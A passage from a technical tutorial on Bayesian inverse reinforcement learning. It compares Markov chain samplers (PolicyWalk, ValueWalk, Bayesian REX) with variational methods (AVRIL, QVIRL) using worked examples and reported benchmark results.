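A simple case shows why this rule gives the right frequencies. If 1 and 2 were the only possible values and the algorithm always proposed the other one, the chain would always move when at 1 but only 85% of the time when at 2. Moves in the two directions are equally frequent when the chain spends 0.85 times as long at 1 as at 2, which is the ratio of their posterior probabilities.

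If the algorithm proposes some moves more often than their reverse, the ratio needs a correction. The general rule, Metropolis-Hastings, divides each product by the probability of proposing that value from the other one. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis use it to infer the reward function and β together. At every step they draw an entirely new pair from the prior, so the prior cancels against the proposal probability and only the ratio of likelihoods remains. Their printed pseudocode divides by the prior once more, which would remove the prior's influence. The correct ratio is the plain likelihood ratio. In tests on 100 random environments, the resulting policies outperformed the simulated teachers, as measured by the teachers' own rewards. But with a long record of feedback, hardly any draw from the prior fits the data, so the sampler rejects almost every proposal.

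### How a chain can mislead

A chain starts at an arbitrary point, so its early values may be very improbable. Users therefore discard the first steps, called the *burn-in*. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis discarded 2,000 steps and found 10,000 samples sufficient.

Successive values also resemble each other, which is called *autocorrelation*. If each value has a correlation of 0.99 with the one before and the correlation fades geometrically, 10,000 samples estimate an average only as precisely as 50 independent ones, so the *effective sample size* is 50. Large steps would reduce the correlation, but the algorithm rejects most of them. Users often *thin* the samples by keeping only every second or tenth one. This adds no information, but it reduces later computation.

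Missing an entire peak is more dangerous because the output shows no sign of it. Suppose the posterior has two equal bell-shaped peaks, one for garden lovers and one for bakery lovers, with centers eight standard deviations apart. The density halfway between them is about 0.0007 times the density at the peaks, so a chain with small steps can stay near the garden peak for many thousands of steps and produce a smooth, stable histogram of only half the posterior. A household assistant that relied on this histogram might buy the non-refundable season pass for a bakery lover.

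The usual check for convergence is to run several chains from different starting points and compare the variation between them with the variation within each. The result, R̂, is close to 1 if the chains agree, but it cannot detect a peak that none of them has visited.

### PolicyWalk

Ramachandran and Amir built the first sampler for this problem, PolicyWalk. A world with N states has N unknown rewards, which the algorithm confines to a grid with spacing δ. At each step, it picks a neighboring grid point at random and applies the accept-or-reject rule.

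Planning from scratch for every proposal would take too long, so the algorithm keeps the current best policy and updates it only when needed. For a fixed policy, the Q-values are a linear function of the rewards and take little work to update. The algorithm then checks whether any action now has a higher Q-value than the one the policy chooses. If not, the policy is still optimal; otherwise, a few rounds of policy iteration, a standard planning method, usually make it optimal again.

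In the street corner example, suppose the chain starts at g = 2 and moves down in steps of 0.1. Turning right stays optimal as long as 0.9g exceeds 0.8, so the first eleven steps, down to g = 0.9, require no new plan. The twelfth step lowers the value of turning right to 0.72, and the optimal policy switches to turning left.

Ramachandran and Amir also proved a bound on the order of N² log(1/ε) for the number of steps the chain needs to come within ε of the posterior. The theorem requires a uniform prior and a cap on the size of the rewards proportional to 1/N. The proof also implicitly limits the number of observed actions to about N.

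They argue that the cap is no real restriction, because the learner can multiply all the rewards by a constant afterwards without changing the best policy. It does restrict the teacher, however. With 100 states, γ = 0.9 and a cap of 0.01, no Q-value is larger than 0.1 in size, so a teacher with β = 1 takes the better of two actions at most 55% of the time. A more reliable teacher needs a larger β, and the bound contains the factor

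$$\exp\left(\frac{4\beta N R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

where R_max is the cap. Even for the nearly random teacher, this is e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. The theorem identifies a case in which the running time grows slowly with the number of states, but it does not tell a user when to stop.

In experiments with 10 to 1,000 states, PolicyWalk recovered rewards and policies better than an earlier method by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell that returns a single reward function. But when Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested PolicyWalk, the chain improved only slightly on its initial reward function, and the result depended mostly on the starting point, which should not matter once a chain has converged.

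They also call PolicyWalk's likelihood ad hoc and probably the method's weakest point. The published likelihood treats the denominator of the Boltzmann formula as a constant, although it depends on the rewards. With γ = 0.9 in a world without end states, adding 1 to every reward adds 10 to every Q-value. This leaves the teacher's choice probabilities unchanged, but at β = 1 it multiplies the published likelihood by e¹⁰, about 22,000, for each observed action. An implementation should keep the denominator, as later ones do.

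### ValueWalk

PolicyWalk still has to plan whenever the best policy changes. Bajgar and colleagues removed planning from the loop in 2024 with ValueWalk, which proposes Q-values instead of rewards. The likelihood depends on the Q-values directly. For the prior, the algorithm uses the one-step route from Q-values to rewards described earlier, known as the inverse Bellman equation:

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, E\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

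Suppose a world has two states, home and garden, and the teacher can stay or go to the other state. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The Q-value of going to the garden from home is 9, and the chain proposes to raise it to 9.5.

| Action | Q before | Reward before | Q after | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home, stay | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 | −0.45 |
| At home, go to the garden | 9 | 0 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
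| In the garden, stay | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| In the garden, go home | 9.1 | 1 | 9.1 | 0.55 |

For example, the new reward for staying at home is 8.1 − 0.9 × 9.5 = −0.45. Changing one Q-value changes three rewards, because being at home is now worth more. With independent standard Gaussian priors on the four rewards, the prior density rises by a factor of 1.13. If the teacher went from home to the garden once and β is 1, the likelihood rises from 0.71 to 0.80, also a factor of 1.13. The ratio is therefore 1.28, so the chain moves.

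The prior needs a correction because it is a density over rewards, while the chain moves among Q-values. Equal volumes of Q-values can correspond to unequal volumes of rewards. The corrected prior is

$$p_Q(Q) = p_R(R)\,\det(I - \gamma \bar P)$$

where P̄ contains the probabilities of moving from each state-action pair to each possible next state and the best action there. In the example the determinant is 0.1, both before and after the proposal, so it cancels. It changes only when a best action changes, so the algorithm can store it between steps.

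If staying were best in both places, the determinant would be 0.01. A sampler without the correction would therefore overstate the odds of "stay wherever you are" against "go to the garden and stay there" by a factor of ten. Bajgar and colleagues report that leaving out the determinant did not significantly change their samples, but the two-state example shows that it can.

Working with Q-values also makes it easy to compute the slope of the log posterior, which *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* requires. This method treats the current hypothesis as a ball on a surface that is lowest where the posterior is highest. It gives the ball a random push, follows its path in small time steps, and proposes its final position as the next hypothesis. Such proposals can be far from the current hypothesis and still have a good chance of acceptance. A refinement called the no-U-turn sampler ends each path when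 it starts to double back.

Bajgar and colleagues measured how many seconds of computing each effective sample took on three grid worlds. They also ran PolicyWalk with a Hamiltonian sampler to separate the effects of the two improvements.

| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian sampling | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
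| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, ValueWalk is 320 times as fast as the original PolicyWalk. Hamiltonian sampling accounts for a factor of 13, and the switch to Q-values accounts for a further factor of 24.

On the smallest grid, statistical tests found no significant difference between the two methods' reward samples in any of the nine states, which is good evidence that both sample from the same distribution. The posterior was also clearly not Gaussian. The teacher always headed for a corner where the episode ended. That corner's reward could be positive, or it could be slightly negative, but only if other rewards were negative too, so that ending the episode avoided worse states. Almost all the samples also assigned a dangerous tile a lower reward than the two tiles below it, which gave the distribution a sharp edge.

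### Choosing the next demonstration

Samples also help a learner decide which demonstration to request next. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025), the learner chooses the teacher's starting state, picking the one whose demonstration should reveal most about where its current policy makes mistakes that greatly reduce reward. The goal is a probably approximately correct (PAC) policy, meaning one whose expected reward is less than ε below the best policy's with probability at least 1 − δ.

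After every demonstration, the learner runs a new Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chain with the no-U-turn sampler on all the data so far. The first 100 steps are warm-up, during which the sampler tunes its step size, starting from 0.1.

| Grid world | Sampler | Samples after warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| 6×6 with three unknown terrain rewards | PolicyWalk | 200 |
| 8×8 with a random reward in every state | ValueWalk | 500 |
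| 10×10 with a random reward in every state | ValueWalk | 1,000 |

The learner keeps every other sample. An earlier version of the study, *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), thinned 200 samples to 50. On one processor thread, sampling takes about five seconds per demonstration on the smallest grid and five minutes on the largest. At five minutes each, the 150 rounds of an experiment take 12.5 hours. Choosing the next starting state takes almost no time.

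These chains are long enough to estimate a probability near 10%, since 500 independent samples would give a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. They are too short to estimate the probability of rare disasters, since an outcome with a posterior probability of 0.1% has a 61% chance of not appearing in any of 500 independent samples.

An older rule, under which the learner requests demonstrations from the states where the teacher's actions are hardest to predict, failed completely on the 6×6 grid. The grid has a "jail" that the teacher cannot leave, where all actions are equally good and therefore unpredictable, so the learner kept requesting demonstrations from there forever. With the new rule, the learner found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs.

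On the 10×10 grid, the learner asked for single actions instead of whole paths. Using a version of the rule that gives more weight to frequently visited states, it met the PAC criterion with ε = δ = 0.1 by the 50th request. Bajgar and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the expected number of requests under the unweighted rule, about nine trillion for this grid. They do not claim that the limit is tight, but it shows that the rule cannot get stuck as the older one did. The proof assumes the exact posterior, whereas the learner uses samples.

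### Several kinds of teacher

Demonstrations often come from many people who want different things, and one reward function fitted to all of them may suit none of them. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, infer the number of teacher types and each type's reward weights. They use a *Gibbs sampler*, which updates one group of unknowns at a time while holding the others fixed. It alternates between two updates, and one round of both is a *sweep*.

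The cluster update assigns each demonstration τ to a type. The probability of an existing type is proportional to the number of other demonstrations in it times the likelihood of τ under that type's weights. The probability of a new type is proportional to a constant α times the likelihood of τ under newly drawn weights. Suppose α is 5, and types 1 and 2 have 12 and 7 other demonstrations. If the likelihoods are 0.001 under type 1, 0.02 under type 2 and 0.002 under the new weights, the products are 0.012, 0.14 and 0.01, so τ joins type 2 with probability 0.86.

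The weight update adds a small random change to each type's weights and applies the accept-or-reject rule, using only the demonstrations currently assigned to that type. Computing each likelihood requires planning with 100 rounds of value iteration.

The test world was a 10×10 grid with colored objects. Each simulated type gave ten demonstrations of 20 steps. Katupilla and Lakshminath scored the grouping with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. With two types, the sampler scored 1.000 after 500 sweeps, which took 134 seconds. The recovered weights were much less accurate. With all weight vectors scaled to length 1, their average distance from the true weights was 1.355, close to the 1.41 between perpendicular vectors. A single reward function fitted to everyone was closer to the true weights, at 1.194.

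With three types, the scores were only 0.58 and 0.48 on two grids. The first grid contained no blue objects, so teachers who liked blue only avoided red and were hard to tell from the third type. On the second, the chain found three types between sweeps 150 and 250 but then merged two of them again. Katupilla and Lakshminath blame overlapping behavior rather than the sampler. This is plausible, since teachers who act alike would also be hard to tell apart under the exact posterior, but they had no exact posterior to compare with.

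Other runs suggest that the chain itself can get stuck. When they stopped the sampler after 300 sweeps on the two-type problem, it still returned three types and scored 0.458 for every α from 1 to 5. They conclude that it needed more sweeps to leave an intermediate peak. The 100-sweep burn-in in their main experiments looks too short for this problem.

To save time, they split the demonstrations among several processors and merged the results after each sweep. These are the figures for 100 sweeps with two types:

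| Processors | Seconds | Speed-up | Grouping score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.15 | 1.00 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 14.91 | 2.76 | 0.905 |
| 4 | 9.70 | 4.24 | 0.457 |
| 8 | 8.58 | 4.79 | 0.140 |
| 16 | 10.28 | 4.00 | 0.035 |

The grouping fails because the merging rule treats two types as the same only if their weights agree to within 10⁻⁶, while each processor changes the weights independently in steps of about 0.01. A single accepted change is enough to split one type into two, and with 16 processors the sampler returned 16 to 18 types. Katupilla and Lakshminath propose assigning demonstrations in parallel but having one process update all the weights.

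### Sampling only the last layer

A neural network that computes rewards from images has far too many parameters for any of these samplers. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduces Bayesian REX, which first trains such a network, then freezes everything except the last layer and runs MCMC on that layer's 64 weights. The method also replaces the likelihood of individual actions with Bradley-Terry comparisons between whole demonstrations, so it requires no planning.

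Since the reward is now a weighted sum of fixed features, the learner can add up the features of each demonstration once and reuse the totals. With 12 demonstrations and 64 features, scoring the demonstrations under each proposed set of weights takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications. On Atari games, the method drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. Brown and colleagues estimate that one sample from standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would take more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor.

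The samples helped identify a policy that exploited the learned reward. In the game Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing had a predicted average return of 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four ordinary policies. But the 5th percentile of its return across the samples was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the ordinary policy. The 5th percentile can also be low for a good policy. In Breakout, it was −370 for a policy that played very well, because the demonstrations had never shown play that good. Adding one ranked example of that policy and one of a policy that did nothing corrected the estimates for both.

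The samples cover only uncertainty about the last layer. If the frozen features do not encode something the teacher cares about, none of the sampled reward functions will depend on it.

### What still limits sampling

ValueWalk avoids the heavy computation of planning by sampling Q-values, and Bayesian REX avoids it by using comparisons. The large number of unknowns is harder to avoid. A world with a million states and four actions has four million Q-values, and the chain has to explore all of them together. Bajgar and colleagues wrote in 2026 that high-dimensional problems are still difficult for MCMC, and they used ValueWalk on 8×8 grids mainly as a reference for judging a faster method.

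When states are continuous, the learner cannot store a Q-value for each one, so ValueWalk samples the parameters of a small neural network that computes the Q-values. It also has to estimate the average over next states in the inverse Bellman equation. Its experiments with continuous states used the next state observed in the data, which gives the exact average only if each action has a single possible result. When actions are continuous, the denominator of the Boltzmann formula also becomes an integral, and approximating it with a simple grid of actions is practical only in a few dimensions.

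Bajgar and colleagues tested this version on three standard control problems: balancing a pole, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a simulated spacecraft. Given 15 demonstrations, the learner performed nearly as well as the teacher. Training took between 2 and 19 hours, even though the networks were very small, with a single layer of 8 units for the pole. A variational method took one to five minutes on the same problems but needed more demonstrations to perform as well.

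## Variational inference checked against sampling

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimization. The learner picks a simple family of distributions, such as all Gaussians, and searches for the member closest to the posterior. This is usually faster, but Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, point out that, unlike Markov chain sampling, it isn't guaranteed to approach the exact posterior in the long run. If the posterior lies outside the chosen family, more computation will not remove the error.

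### The evidence lower bound

Let h be a hypothesis about the teacher and q(h) the probability that the approximation gives it. The usual measure of closeness is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero if q equals the posterior and positive otherwise:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid D)) = \sum_h q(h) \ln \frac{q(h)}{P(h \mid D)}$$

The learner cannot compute this directly, because P(h | D) contains the unknown normalizing constant P(D). Substituting Bayes' rule moves the constant out of the sum:

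$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid D)) = \ln P(D) - \sum_h q(h) \ln \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{q(h)}$$

The sum on the right is the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO. It contains only the prior, the likelihood and q, all of which the learner knows. Since ln P(D) is the same for every q, raising the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount. The ELBO can never exceed ln P(D), the log of the evidence, because the divergence is never negative. It also has a second form:

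$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q) = E_q[\ln P(D \mid h)] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, P(h))$$

The first term is higher when q favors hypotheses that explain the feedback. The second penalizes distance from the prior.

### What independence loses

The most common choice is the *mean-field* family, which treats the unknowns as independent. For the kitchen robot, this means one number a for the probability that the teacher wants A and another number b for the probability of "approval". After the first plus, the ELBO is highest when

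$$\ln\frac{a}{1-a} = b\ln\frac{0.315}{0.035} + (1-b)\ln\frac{0.075}{0.120}, \qquad \ln\frac{b}{1-b} = a\ln\frac{0.315}{0.075} + (1-a)\ln\frac{0.035}{0.120}$$

The four numbers in each equation are the products of prior and likelihood from the earlier table. The robot guesses b, computes a from the first equation, puts a into the second to get a new b, and repeats. Starting from b = 0.7, it gets a = 0.80, then b = 0.71, and after a few more rounds a and b settle at 0.81 and 0.72.

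| Hypothesis | Exact posterior | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|
| Wants A, approval | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Wants A, encouragement | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Wants B, approval | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Wants B, encouragement | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| *Wants A, in total* | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| *Approval, in total* | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The approximation identifies the leading hypothesis correctly, but it ranks the second most probable one, an encouraging teacher who wants B, last. Both totals are also too high. Multiplying the two exact totals would have kept them correct, but would have given a divergence of 0.166 instead of 0.146, so the optimizer returns the overconfident answer.

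The error grows if the robot discards its record of the teacher's button presses. When the teacher later presses plus after the spilled water, the exact probability of "wants A" drops from 0.72 to 0.48. A robot that had stored only the mean-field answer would stay at 0.81, because that approximation treats the buttons and the cups as independent, so learning about the buttons doesn't change its estimate for the cups. A robot that kept both presses and fitted a new mean-field approximation to them would get 0.46, close to the exact answer.

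### Why the distributions come out too narrow

Blei and colleagues trace the overconfidence to the direction of the divergence. KL(q‖p) is an average over q, so it penalizes q heavily for covering regions where the posterior is nearly zero and much less for leaving out regions where the posterior is substantial.

For Gaussians, the effect has an exact size. If the posterior is Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, the best approximation with independent components has the right mean, and its variances are

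$$v_i = \frac{1}{(\Sigma^{-1})_{ii}}$$

Margossian and Saul (2023) prove in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* that approximating a Gaussian posterior with a Gaussian whose components are independent never overestimates the variances, and underestimates at least one if any components of the posterior are correlated. With two components and a correlation of ρ, each estimated variance is 1 − ρ² times the true variance, or 19% of it when ρ is 0.9. In their experiments with non-Gaussian posteriors, some variances were too large, but on average they were still too small.

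For example, demonstrations show which action is better but reveal little about the overall level of the Q-values. Suppose the learner's posterior for two Q-values has a variance of 0.2 for their difference and 2 for their sum. The two Q-values then have a correlation of 0.82. The best approximation that treats them as independent has a variance of 0.36 for both the difference and the sum. It therefore makes the learner less sure than it should be about which action is better, and far too sure about how good the two are overall.

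A posterior with two peaks makes the approximation too narrow in a different way. For the previous section's two equal peaks eight standard deviations apart, a Gaussian that covers only one peak has a divergence of 0.69, compared with 2.1 for a wide Gaussian with the correct mean and variance. An optimizer will therefore fit either the garden lovers or the bakery lovers and ignore the other group, much as a stuck Markov chain does.

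### Amortized inference

Fitting a separate distribution for each of millions of unknowns takes too long. *Amortized inference* instead trains one network to map data to the parameters of an approximate posterior. Training is slow, but each later use takes a single pass through the network.

A shared network can fit worse than separate distributions would, and this difference is called the *amortization gap*. Margossian and Blei (2023) show in *Amortized Variational Inference* that a network can generally close the gap if each unknown is linked only to its own data and to quantities that all the unknowns share. The example of the robot with 100 chores meets this condition, because each button press depends only on the teacher's wish for that chore and on the shared meaning of the buttons. Two chores that received the same press should get the same answer, so a network can give that answer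 with only the press as input. If the teacher's wish for one chore depended on their wish for the previous one, the gap would generally remain, even if the network also took neighboring presses as input. A network that closes the gap is only as good as separate mean-field fits, so it still has the errors that come from assuming independence.

### AVRIL

Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied these ideas to demonstrations. Their method, Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL), trains two networks together:

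- The *reward encoder* takes a state, or a state and an action, and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian over its reward.
- The *Q-network* outputs one Q-value for each action and predicts what the teacher will do.

Because the encoder amortizes over states, it can give a reward distribution for a state that no demonstration visited, but it must be retrained for each new teacher.

A standard ELBO would require the Q-values for every reward function drawn from the encoder, and therefore a new plan for each. AVRIL uses a single Q-network for the whole distribution instead. A step from (s, a) to (s′, a′) then implies a reward of Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′), and AVRIL adds a term that favors implied rewards the encoder considers probable. The full objective, summed over the demonstrated steps, is

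$$\sum_{D}\left[\ln \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta Q(s,b)}} - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(R)\,\|\,P(R)\big) + \lambda \ln q\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma Q(s',a')\big)\right]$$

where λ sets the strength of the link. Chan and van der Schaar call this step "theoretically suspect", since each set of Q-values belongs to one reward function. At the street corner, a single Q-network cannot represent a learner that is unsure whether turning left or right is better for the teacher.

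#### The constraint weight

The weight λ also affects how uncertain AVRIL appears to be. Take one state with a standard Gaussian prior, hold the implied reward at 0, and let the encoder output a mean of 0 and a variance of v. The part of the objective that depends on v is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-\lambda)\ln v - v\big]$$

This is highest at v = 1 − λ. With λ = 0.1 the variance stays near the prior's, with λ = 0.9 it falls to 0.1, and at λ = 1 or above it is zero. The number of demonstrations does not affect the variance, because a hundred visits to the state multiply both terms by a hundred. In this simple case, the width of the distribution therefore depends on λ, which the programmer chooses, and not on the strength of the evidence.

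Bajgar and colleagues found the same pattern on a 3×3 grid with a prior standard deviation of 66. At λ = 0.1, AVRIL essentially returned the prior. At 0.2, the standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five of the nine states, although it was between 40 and 64 in samples from the true posterior. At 0.5, it was below 0.001 in eight states. The standard deviation collapsed at a lower λ than in the one-state calculation, which leaves out the links between states. Bajgar and colleagues add that the original AVRIL paper gives no guidance on choosing λ.

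#### What the original tests measured

Chan and van der Schaar tested AVRIL mainly on hospital records from intensive care, where a learner cannot try treatments on patients. AVRIL predicted doctors' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics more accurately than five other methods. The learned reward for ventilating a patient rose as blood oxygen fell below average, which makes medical sense. On three simulated control problems, AVRIL matched the demonstrator given up to 15 demonstrations.

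These tests measure how well AVRIL imitates, which is little evidence of whether its uncertainty is right. The closest check of the posterior was a set of heat maps for one small grid, which showed a high standard deviation where the teacher had rarely been. That is the right pattern, but only a comparison with samples could have shown whether the standard deviations were the right size.

### QVIRL

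Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning (QVIRL), which Bajgar and colleagues introduced in 2026, models uncertainty over Q-values. On a small grid, it fits one Gaussian to all of them, including their correlations. In larger worlds, a network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and an embedding (a short list of numbers) for each state and action. Q-values with similar embeddings are highly correlated. Modelling these correlations avoids the mean-field assumption, but two calculations still need approximations.

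#### The maximum of uncertain values

To get from Q-values to rewards, QVIRL uses the inverse Bellman equation, as ValueWalk does. The equation contains the value of the best next action, and the maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. QVIRL uses a method that Charles Clark published in 1961. For two jointly Gaussian values, the mean of the larger one is

$$E[\max(Q_1,Q_2)] = \mu_1\Phi(\nu) + \mu_2\Phi(-\nu) + \omega\,\varphi(\nu), \qquad \nu = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\omega}$$

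where ω is the standard deviation of Q₁ − Q₂. A similar formula gives the variance. Clark's method treats the result as Gaussian, takes the maximum of that and the third action's value, and continues until it has included every action.

Suppose two next actions have independent Q-values with means 1 and 0.5 and variances of 1. The formulas give the larger of the two a mean of 1.35 and a variance of 0.70. Bajgar and colleagues also tested a shortcut that uses the distribution of the action with the highest mean, here mean 1 and variance 1. With γ = 0.9, the shortcut would overestimate the current reward by 0.31. When one next action is clearly best, the shortcut and the formulas give the same result. They recommend the shortcut as a starting point for anyone reimplementing the method.

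#### The probability of a choice

The second approximation is for the Boltzmann choice probability averaged over the uncertain Q-values. For two actions, it is

$$P(a_1) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta(\mu_1-\mu_2)}{\sqrt{1+3\beta^2\omega^2/\pi^2}}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function. With β = 2, a mean gap of 1 and ω = 1, this gives 0.79, and numerical integration gives 0.78. If the learner were certain of the gap, the probability would be 0.88.

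QVIRL then takes the logarithm of this average, whereas the ELBO uses the average of the logarithm, so QVIRL's objective penalizes wide distributions less. Suppose a teacher with β = 1 chooses between two final options 100 times and picks the first option 73 times, and the prior for the gap in their value is a standard Gaussian. The exact posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.22. The data enter QVIRL's objective only through the average choice probability, which a wide distribution can match as well as a narrow one. The Gaussian that maximizes this objective has a standard deviation of 0.89. It is too wide, while variational posteriors are usually too narrow. The error should matter most when the learner sees many choices in the same state.

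### The comparison with sampling

Bajgar and colleagues tested both methods on 100 random 8×8 grid worlds. They drew each state's reward from a Gaussian with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 3. A simulated teacher with β = 2 gave five demonstrations of five steps each. They compared the results with 5,000 samples from ValueWalk, the Markov chain method of the previous section. All three methods had the correct prior and β, so the test isolates the error due to approximation.

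| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the reference posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Log density at the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| Teacher's choice probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91% | 91% | 73% |
| Distance between predicted choice probabilities and the reference | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

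The first row uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It has the same units as the rewards. The last row uses total variation, which runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions that don't overlap.

AVRIL's intervals are clearly too narrow. Its 90% intervals contained the true value about half the time, even though Bajgar and colleagues had chosen the λ that brought AVRIL closest to the reference on ten separate worlds. They had also adapted AVRIL to use the known transition probabilities in every state, since the original version learns only from demonstrated steps.

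QVIRL's 90% coverage is good but easy to achieve. The true rewards came from the prior, so a learner that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also have achieved 90% coverage. That learner's log density would have been about −2.52, only slightly worse than ValueWalk's −2.43. The teacher visited at most 25 of the 64 states, and even the reference posterior contains little information about the reward of a typical state. The distance of 0.49 is therefore better evidence for QVIRL than the coverage.

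#### What the errors did to behavior

The demonstrations had more effect on what the learner did. Bajgar and colleagues computed two policies from each posterior. The first maximizes the average return. The second is more cautious and maximizes the average return over the worst 10% of cases, called the *conditional value at risk*. On their scale, 0 is the return of random behavior and 100 is the best possible return under the true reward function. Scores under the reference posterior can exceed 100 because some of its reward functions allow higher returns.

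| Policy | True reward | Average over the reference posterior | Worst 10% of the reference posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, cautious | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, cautious | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

For ordinary planning, QVIRL did about five points worse than sampling. AVRIL did worse than random behavior, although its predictions of the teacher's choices were nearly as close to the reference as QVIRL's.

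QVIRL did worse in the tail. Its cautious policy lowered average return by 17 points and raised return in the worst 10% of cases by only 0.7 points, well within the standard errors of about 3 to 4 points. ValueWalk's ordinary policy did better in those cases than QVIRL's cautious one. Accurate means and 90% intervals may therefore not be enough for a designer who wants a posterior to help avoid rare disasters.

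The width of a posterior can determine which action a learner takes, even in a very small world. In another example from the same paper, a learner knows almost everything except the reward of one tile on a shortcut. With QVIRL's posterior, the shortcut has an expected value of 8.0 and the detour 5.2. A cautious learner subtracts two standard deviations, values the shortcut at 2.7, and takes the detour. If the approximation had halved the standard deviation, the same learner would have valued the shortcut at about 5.35 and taken it.

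#### Choosing what to ask

Bajgar and colleagues also let the learner choose the starting states of up to 30 further demonstrations on the grid worlds. QVIRL improved almost as fast as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten demonstrations. Existing rules for choosing starting states require uncertainty about Q-values, which AVRIL does not provide, so the researchers had to draw reward functions from its encoder and plan for each one. QVIRL's result suggests that its lenient objective did little harm with up to 155 observed actions, at least for choosing starting states.

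### Where no reference exists

QVIRL is meant for problems too large for sampling, where nobody can check its posterior this way. Bajgar and colleagues trained it on two Atari games from raw images, with 20 demonstrations per game. They compared it with IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that learns a single estimate, and with behavior cloning, which predicts the teacher's actions.

| Method | Pong score | Space Invaders score |
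|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 19.1 | 597 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | 740 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | 658 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 |

QVIRL also gave much higher probabilities than the other methods to the teacher's actions in demonstrations not used in training. Its log-likelihood on Pong was −2.1, compared with −12.4 for IQ-Learn. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because only QVIRL averages its probabilities over its uncertainty. Averaging makes predictions less extreme, which reduces the penalty for confident mistakes.

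In simulated lunar landing and highway driving tasks, QVIRL reached the teacher's level with fewer demonstrations than the other methods, which caught up by 15 demonstrations on the landing task and by 3 on the driving task. On the landing task, choosing starting states using QVIRL's uncertainty estimates worked substantially better than choosing them at random. This does not show that the estimates are accurate, because they could rank states correctly and still be too high or too low.

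The calibration may not carry over to continuous worlds, because QVIRL handles the divergence from the prior differently there. On a grid, QVIRL can compute the divergence over all states, and Bayes' rule fixes its weight relative to the likelihood. In continuous worlds, it estimates the divergence from small batches of states and multiplies it by a weight that the programmer has to choose. This weight affects the width of the posterior, as AVRIL's λ does despite its different role, but the grid experiments did not test it.

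One group built ValueWalk and QVIRL and adapted AVRIL for the test, so the comparison would be more convincing if other researchers replicated it. ValueWalk's agreement with PolicyWalk on a small grid gives some independent support for using ValueWalk as the reference.

### When the reward itself is random

A variational method can also produce a distribution that describes variation in the reward itself rather than the learner's uncertainty about it. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) models rewards that vary from one occasion to the next. For example, a bakery that is sometimes sold out has a random reward even for a learner that knows exactly how often this happens. More demonstrations should shrink the learner's uncertainty about the average reward, but not the day-to-day variation.

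The method uses the whole distribution of total reward. It assumes that the teacher should do at least as well as the learner at every level, from the worst outcomes to the best, and measures how much a candidate reward distribution violates this assumption. It then uses e raised to minus the violation as a likelihood and maximizes an evidence lower bound (ELBO). In one test, a risk-averse simulated teacher could go to a reliable goal or to one with a variable reward, and chose the reliable goal in nine of ten demonstrations. The method recovered both goals and the variability of the second goal's reward.

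Wu and colleagues also applied it to 159 recordings of mice exploring an arena. The average rewards inferred from behavior correlated with measured dopamine at about 0.3, and a skewed distribution matched the variation in dopamine better than a Gaussian did.

They report that Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the variance in the first test. A Bayesian posterior over a fixed reward function describes what the learner does not know and should narrow as evidence accumulates, so this result is not a calibration failure. Their own distribution would be a poor substitute for such a posterior, because the violation compares two distributions and does not grow with the number of demonstrations, so more data do not increase its weight against the prior. The derivation also assumes that the likelihood's normalizing constant is the same for every reward function, which is generally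 false, as the inverse reward design example showed.

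## Learning what the feedback means

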